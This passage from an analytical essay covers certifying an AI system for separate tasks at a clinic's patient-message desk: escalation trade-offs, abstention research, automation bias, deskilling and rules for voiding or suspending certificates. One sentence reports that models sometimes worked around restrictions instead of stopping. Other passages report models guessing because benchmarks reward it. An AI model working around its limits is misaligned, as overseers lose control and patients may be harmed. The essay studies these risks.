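of complete requests correctly. The clinic then runs the same requests from beginning to end, with the same pharmacist grading them. A result near 93% would mean that little goes wrong between steps. A result of 85% would mean that the step tests had left something out, perhaps because the system skips the blood tests unless somebody tells it to look. If the score recovers when the clinic supplies a fixed order of steps, the clinic has found the missing part and can write it into the software. A result above 93% would suggest that the system catches some of its own errors, or that its errors fall on the same requests.

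### When a task stands alone

A system can do well on separate tasks and still do poorly at the role that combines them, which is a strong argument against treating a set of task certificates as certification for the role. Supporters of whole-role certification are right that only a test of the role can settle whether a system can do it, but task certificates can still be useful. Hong and colleagues removed one basic chart-making task from their evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now automates part of that work, which is sensible whether or not any of the six models can do a researcher's job.

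Epoch's results also understate what models can do there, because a task is removed from the test once a model can do it.

A supporter of per-task certification still has to show that the task is separate from the rest of the role. A useful test is whether someone can do the task correctly without information or decisions that belong to the rest of the role. Making a basic chart passes this test if someone has already decided what the chart should show. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and decide for itself what to show, it included far too much information, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style.

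At the clinic, the answer often depends on how the certificate describes the task.

| Task | What the right answer may depend on | Does it stand alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the clinic opens on Saturday | The published hours | Yes |
| Renew a blood pressure tablet | Recent blood tests; a specialist's change last week | Only if the system can see both |
| Explain what a cholesterol result means | The patient's other risks; why the doctor ordered the test | The general explanation does; advice about treatment doesn't |
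| Choose which patient the nurse calls first | Every other message in the queue | No, unless the task is to sort the whole queue |

The clinic can check its answers by experiment. It gives a pharmacist 200 old refill requests with only the information that the system would receive, and records her decisions. Some weeks later, she decides the same requests again with the full chart, the recent messages and a chance to ask the patient's doctor. Suppose the extra information changes four decisions from renewing to refusing. Then even a perfect system with the limited information would have an unsafe renewal rate of about 2%, twenty times the 1 in 1,000 that the refill certificate allows. To fix this, the clinic has to give the system more information or exclude the kinds of request in which the extra information mattered.

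If none of the 200 decisions changes, the true rate of changed decisions could still be about 1.5%, so the experiment can more easily show that a task doesn't stand alone than prove that it does. But it takes little enough work that the clinic can run it before spending months on test cases, and if a decision does change, the pharmacist may be able to say which missing fact changed her mind.

Under staged entrustment, if the clinic certifies refills in March and laboratory results in June, it should test messages that involve both before letting the system handle them together. A patient whose potassium is high may need an explanation of the result and a different answer about refilling her tablets, and the two separate certificates give no evidence that the system will connect the result to the refill.

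Even when each task can stand alone, handing all of them to the system can leave a gap. The receptionist who used to reschedule blood tests may have noticed when a patient kept postponing one, although this was never on her list of duties. Once the system does the scheduling, nobody will notice unless the clinic gives somebody that job, for instance by sending a nurse a weekly list of patients who have postponed a test more than once. The clinic will think of a few such lists in advance, but it will probably discover the need for others only after the receptionist has stopped reading the messages.

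## Do the limits hold once the system is in use?

Suppose the clinic has certified the system for refills. A patient writes to ask for more of her blood pressure tablets and adds in the last line that she goes wobbly when she stands up. The certificate excludes refill requests that also mention a symptom, so a person should answer this one.

The clinic's software first checks everything it can by rule, such as the patient's age, the drug and whether a photograph is attached, and finds no reason to stop. The AI system then has to recognise that "wobbly" is a symptom. If it does, it escalates the message to the pharmacist; otherwise, it renews the tablets. The pharmacist reviews 50 of the 58 or so renewals sent each week, so she has about an 87% chance of seeing this one, but only after the prescription has gone out. The software logs the message, the system's version, its decision and any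 correction.

The log has to include the messages that the system did not escalate, because a clinic that reads only the escalated ones will find needless escalations but not the symptoms that the system missed.

### Fifty urgent reports that stay with the system

Suppose the clinic now lets the system answer everything except urgent reports, which it must pass to the nurse. It recognises 90% of them and needlessly escalates 5% of the other messages. Over a year:

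- 500 × 0.10 = 50 urgent reports stay with the system
- 50 × 0.20 = 10 of those go wrong, if it handles 80% correctly as usual
- 9,500 × 0.05 = 475 routine messages go to staff

The nurse receives 450 + 475 = 925 messages, about half of them urgent. If she mishandles 5% of the urgent ones, about 33 urgent reports go wrong in total. The total would be 100 if the system answered every urgent report and 25 if the nurse did.

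Ten errors is probably too low, because the 50 reports that stay are the ones the system failed to recognise. If it treats them all as routine, it could get all 50 wrong.

The clinic can make the system more cautious, at a price in staff time. The recognition rates in this table are invented.

| Setting | Urgent reports recognised | Other messages escalated | Urgent reports left with the system | Errors among them | Messages sent to staff | Coverage |
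|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Relaxed | 80% | 2% | 100 | 20 | 590 | 94% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 50 | 10 | 925 | 91% |
| Cautious | 98% | 25% | 10 | 2 | 2,865 | 71% |

Moving from the middle setting to the cautious one prevents eight errors and sends staff another 1,940 messages. At five minutes each, that is about 160 hours of work, or 20 hours per error prevented. A clinic might accept that much work to prevent a missed heart attack, but not a delayed appointment.

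Selective prediction is the general name for this approach. The system estimates its chance of being right and answers only above a threshold. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs L, and passing the case on is worth nothing either way. With a chance p of being right, answering is worthwhile when

p − (1 − p)L > 0, which gives p > L / (1 + L)

The threshold is 90% if a wrong reply does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, and 99% if it does 99 times as much.

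This rule ignores how good the nurse is. Under a related method called learning to defer, the system escalates a case when the person is likely to do enough better to justify the extra time. Suppose the system has a 97% chance of answering a question about drug interactions correctly, and the nurse has a 90% chance. The system should keep the question even if 97% is below its usual threshold. It should probably escalate a message from a patient the nurse has known for ten years. To set up this method, the clinic needs records of how the nurse does on all kinds of message, including those it plans to give to the system.

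### Real messages from patients

In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a plan very similar to the clinic's. They used 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, excluding purely administrative messages and refill requests. Three physicians judged each message independently, and 165 (8.2%) described a hazard. The researchers instructed three language models to put safety first and to escalate when in doubt. They also tested simpler programs and combinations of tools.

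| Tool | Hazards caught | Share of all messages flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 1% |
| Word-frequency program, set to catch at least 85% | 85.5% | 73% |
| At least two of 13 tools flag the message | 93.9% | 88% |

The results in the last two rows are much weaker than they look. A clinic that sent a random 73% of messages to staff would catch about 73% of the hazards, so the word-frequency program improved on chance by only about 13 percentage points. GPT-5.5 caught twice as many hazards as flagging the same number of messages at random would have, but it missed two-thirds of them.

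Basu and colleagues decided beforehand that a tool working without a clinician should catch at least 80% of hazards and correctly clear at least 80% of the other messages. None of the 13 tools, and none of the hundreds of combinations the team tried, met that standard.

The same models did far better on 41 cases written by physicians, where GPT-5.5 caught 85% of the hazards and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 81%. When the researchers gave the models similar messages with the right labels, both caught every hazard in the physicians' cases. On the real messages, the same help lowered their catch rates to 26% and 22%. A clinic that tested only on the physicians' cases could have certified a system that misses most hazards in real messages.

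Developers have since released stronger models. Each tool also received only one message, without the patient's record or a chance to ask a question. The patients were not typical, as they visited emergency departments about four times a year on average. A clinic may well do better with a current model that can ask about chest pain, but it should test its system on its own messages before assuming that it recognises 90% of urgent reports.

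### Knowing when to decline

A system that can't recognise an emergency might still recognise that it is unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain why language models are often bad at this. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. Developers choose between models partly by those scores, which favours models that guess.

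The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, gave four leading models of late 2025 more than 4,000 factual questions and told them how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. All four declined more often as the penalty rose. But when the penalty was three or nine points, every model scored below zero, and it would have scored zero by declining every question.

In a simple check, the model answered twice and declined if it judged that its answers disagreed. With a penalty of one point, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. The clinic could use the same check for each message, though it won't catch an error that the system makes both times.

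Newer models are much better at declining to answer when they don't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. The best model now scores 54. In late 2025, even the best models scored barely above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025), but the questions have changed since then, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

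The models still differ greatly in how they reach a good score. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% wrong. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it gets about 59% right and only 5% wrong, and mostly declines the rest. A clinic would probably prefer Gemini's pattern if it had a nurse on hand to take the declined questions, but might not otherwise.

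A high rate of declining to answer can also be misleading, because it doesn't show that a model is following the confidence threshold it was given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, studied 12 versions of small open models. When the instructions said to answer only if at least 75% sure, telling the models to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. But raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect.

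Large models respond more to a stated threshold, but the wording matters for them too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), instructions that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 at most thresholds, and the researchers tried 20 paraphrases to find ones that worked. A clinic that changes models may therefore have to rewrite and retest its instructions on when to decline.

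Alternatively, the model can estimate its confidence and ordinary software can apply the threshold, so that raising the threshold never increases coverage. Moon found that this worked well at a 50% threshold when the confidence scores had been adjusted using the same kind of question. When the adjustment was learned on one set of questions and applied to another, the method did worse at a 75% threshold than offering "I abstain" as an option. The clinic would therefore have to adjust the scores using its own messages, and do so again when its patients change.

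Knowing how confident to be in an answer is also a different ability from recognising that a question shouldn't be answered. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that the two abilities are distinct even when tested on the same questions, and that no single signal captures both. A patient who writes "Can I stop the white one?" may be taking two white tablets. The system could answer with justified confidence about one of them but be wrong about which one she meant.

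*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested this kind of ambiguity with instructions to robots. Six leading models declined 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the picture, but only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to more than one object. Within OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family, more reasoning made models less likely to decline, perhaps because they used it to find a way to carry out the instruction. *EARS* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark on which strong reasoning models also often answered when they should have declined. The clinic shouldn't expect a higher reasoning setting to make its system more cautious.

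### Instructions and locked doors

Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged only 13 of the 2,000 Medicaid messages, although it had been told to escalate when in doubt. A written limit works only if the model understands the rule, recognises that a case falls under it, and follows it. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

A clinic can build some limits into the software so that they don't depend on the model at all.

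| Limit | How to build it in | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No lithium renewals | The pharmacy connection rejects lithium | The system tells the patient to use up her old tablets |
| No changes to the record | Read-only access | A member of staff copies a wrong reply into the record |
| No messages from heart patients | Software sends them to the nurse by name | The record doesn't mention the heart disease |
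| No messages that mention a symptom | A separate program screens the text, but only imperfectly | Both programs miss "wobbly" |

Software can check the first three limits by looking up facts. The last depends on meaning, so another model has to judge it, and that model may miss the same problems as the system it is checking. The clinic should also check what each tool allows. If the system can send free text to the pharmacy, it can request lithium that way even though the prescription form blocks it.

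Even a perfect block on an AI system's actions doesn't limit the advice it gives. On a message desk, replying to patients may be the most dangerous thing the system can do. A system that can only write to patients can still tell someone with chest pain to wait until Monday.

A built-in limit can also do harm. If the system switches off automatically at six o'clock and nobody reads messages until morning, an urgent report that the system might have recognised waits all night. Every limit therefore needs another route for the cases it blocks.

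In *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, Pan, Liu and Liu (2026) propose setting such limits by task. They sort tasks into four tiers, from decisions that only a physician may make, such as chemotherapy doses, to routine steps that software may carry out under fixed rules, such as scheduling a follow-up. A task moves to a stricter tier when the patient is unstable, the data are incomplete or an error would be hard to reverse. Nobody has yet tested the scheme in practice, but one advantage is that the same task can require more supervision for one patient than for another.

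### When people follow bad advice

When a pharmacist approves each prescription renewal before it goes out, how much protection she adds depends on whether she would notice a wrong one.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews experiments on doctors who use AI. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The drop may not be as large in a clinic, because the researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would get wrong, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

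A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. This was another small study with an unusually high error rate, but it concerns the kind of error that matters most at the message desk, where a nurse scanning messages the system has marked as routine may miss an emergency she would have caught in an unsorted pile.

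Training may not solve this. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the effect. In a further experiment, wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert, so the clinic would have some of the same trouble with a senior colleague who was confident but wrong.

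People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the refill system just meets its limit of one unsafe renewal in 1,000, a pharmacist who reviews 50 renewals a week will see an unsafe one about every 20 weeks. She could approve every renewal without reading it and seem reliable for months.

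The clinic can measure her attention by planting invented renewals with known errors. Two a week would give it about 100 in a year. If she caught 80, the clinic would know her review finds roughly 80% of errors of that kind. Planting errors also makes them less rare, which may help her find the real ones.

### Losing practice

The nurse's work also changes once the system takes the routine messages. She will see mostly emergencies and puzzling cases, and may lose her sense of what an ordinary message looks like. If the system is then suspended, she will have to do work she hasn't done for a year.

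The closest evidence is a study, described by Sánchez, of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began to use AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy. In procedures without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. Different patients or other changes over those months could explain part of the drop, and the study can't show whether it lasts. These doctors also had the AI's help in many procedures, whereas the nurse would lose practice because she no longer receives the routine messages.

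Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, built a mathematical model of how this might develop. Skill grows with practice and fades without it. If a worker always delegates the same share p of tasks, skill settles at

(1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

where 1 is full skill and Δ is how strongly skill fades compared with how strongly practice builds it. With Δ at 1, a worker who delegates half the tasks ends up with half of full skill.

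The outcome is less stable if people delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do, because they then practise less, get worse and delegate still more. In the model, workers end up either fully skilled and working alone or unskilled and delegating everything, depending on where they start. A better AI system makes the second outcome more likely, and results can improve for a while before they get worse. Huang and Vishnoi have not fitted the model to real workers, so it is only a reason to watch for this pattern. A clinic could stop the share of delegated work from rising by having staff answer a fixed sample of routine messages without the system. Their answers would also give the clinic a current human baseline.

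### Where review has worked

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that most needed only one radiologist. Sánchez reports that radiologists using it found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so the lighter workload does not seem to have left more cancers undetected.

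*For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But reviewers find omissions harder to spot than wrong statements, because nothing on the page draws attention to what is missing. A reviewer would struggle to notice, for example, that a reply explaining a potassium result perfectly had left out "stop taking these tablets".

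Clinicians don't always accept what AI gives them. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital started from the AI's draft for 58% of 919 replies, but only about a quarter of all the replies kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in other real-world pilots, uptake was low, editing was almost universal, and time savings were inconsistent. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, found no sign that doctors were copying the assessments of a chatbot that had interviewed their patients.

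These clinicians may have been careful partly because the drafts needed so much work. As quality improves and errors become rarer, checking the drafts will feel less necessary.

Sánchez suggests that review works best when people can easily check the AI's output. A radiologist can look at a marked area in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. In a trial with difficult written cases, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested several reasons why access helped so little, including poor prompting and physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but did not test them.

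The clinic can make checking easier by showing the pharmacist the latest kidney test and its date beside each proposed renewal. For an urgent message, the nurse could record her own judgement before she sees the system's. That takes longer, but her first opinion is then independent, and the clinic can count how often she changes it for the worse.

### Changes that should void a certificate

A reviewer who sees one case at a time can't tell whether a system works across the whole population. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, and clinicians saw its alerts every day, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers examined more than 38,000 hospital stays, they found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

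The clinic therefore needs regular counts from the log, and rules for what happens when the system or its work changes. For the refill certificate, the rules could be these:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| New model version under an agreed plan | Valid once the version passes the refill tests |
| New version without notice or outside the plan | Void |
| New tool, such as permission to edit records | Void |
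| New instructions or reference documents | Void until the clinic retests every task that uses them |
| Less review, or a higher bar for escalation | Void, because the certified error rate depended on both |
| More requests of a kind already tested | Valid, but the clinic recalculates the expected errors |
| A new group of patients, such as children | Doesn't cover them |
| A safety warning about one drug | Suspended for that drug |

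The FDA's predetermined change control plans are a good model for the agreed plan. In them, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one and what counts as passing, and assesses the benefits and risks.

The clinic's plan could let the vendor add newly approved blood pressure drugs or replace the model with its successor. Each new version would draft replies alongside the current one, without sending them, until it had passed tests on saved and recent cases. The plan would not cover reading photographs of pill bottles, because the clinic has never tested that. It also has to cover the clinic's own changes, such as rewritten instructions.

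Some changes are too gradual for anyone to report. Suppose the nurse complains, with good reason, about 475 needless escalations a year, and a colleague moves the system from the middle setting to the relaxed one. Needless escalations drop to 190, but the number of urgent reports left with the system doubles from 50 to 100. Later, someone sees that the system explains blood tests well and starts sending it questions about scans. After a year of such changes, the system may be doing work it was never certified to do.

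Someone who doesn't run the desk could catch this by checking 100 handled messages each month against the certificate's limits. The clinic can also track how often reviewers overrule the system, as Pan and colleagues recommend. If the rate falls, the system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading, and the planted errors can help the clinic tell which.

### Suspending one task

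A clinic that can only ignore a problem or close the whole desk will be tempted to ignore the problem. It can avoid that choice by deciding in advance what would suspend each task and making sure each task can be switched off without stopping the others.

At 50 a week, the pharmacist reviews about 650 renewals in three months. If unsafe renewals occur at the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000, she will see at least one in about half of all quarters, so closing the task each time would be excessive. One unsafe renewal could instead return the task to full review before anything is sent, and three in a quarter could suspend it. Three or more would occur in only about 3% of quarters at the permitted rate, but in about 96% if the true rate had risen to 1 in 100. These figures assume that she notices every error, so a clinic should use a lower trigger if planted cases show that she misses some.

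Missed emergencies are too rare to track by counting them in a random sample. Under the middle setting, the system keeps about 9,075 messages a year, and only 50 of them are urgent. A random check of 100 messages a month would find an urgent one about every two months. The clinic would learn more by looking up which patients went to an emergency department within a few days of a reply and reading their messages first. It should suspend the task immediately after any death or serious injury that may be linked to a reply, whatever the count.

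The system should also stop doing a task when the clinic no longer gets evidence about its performance on that task. If the pharmacist is on leave for two weeks and nobody replaces her, reported errors will fall to zero, but the clinic won't know how well the system is doing.

Being able to switch tasks off separately doesn't help when they share a fault. If an outdated medication list caused the bad renewals, the system may also be giving bad explanations of laboratory results, and the clinic should suspend both tasks. The certificate for each task should therefore name the records and tools the task depends on.

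Before the task restarts, the corrected system should pass new test cases, including messages like the ones it got wrong. A correction to the refill instructions may need only the refill tests, but a new model needs tests for every task.

Staff also have to take over any work suspended from the system. Refills come to about 12 a working day, or an hour at five minutes each, which the pharmacist might absorb. Handling all the messages the system keeps would take about three hours a day. If the clinic has already cut those staff hours, switching the system off will be very hard.
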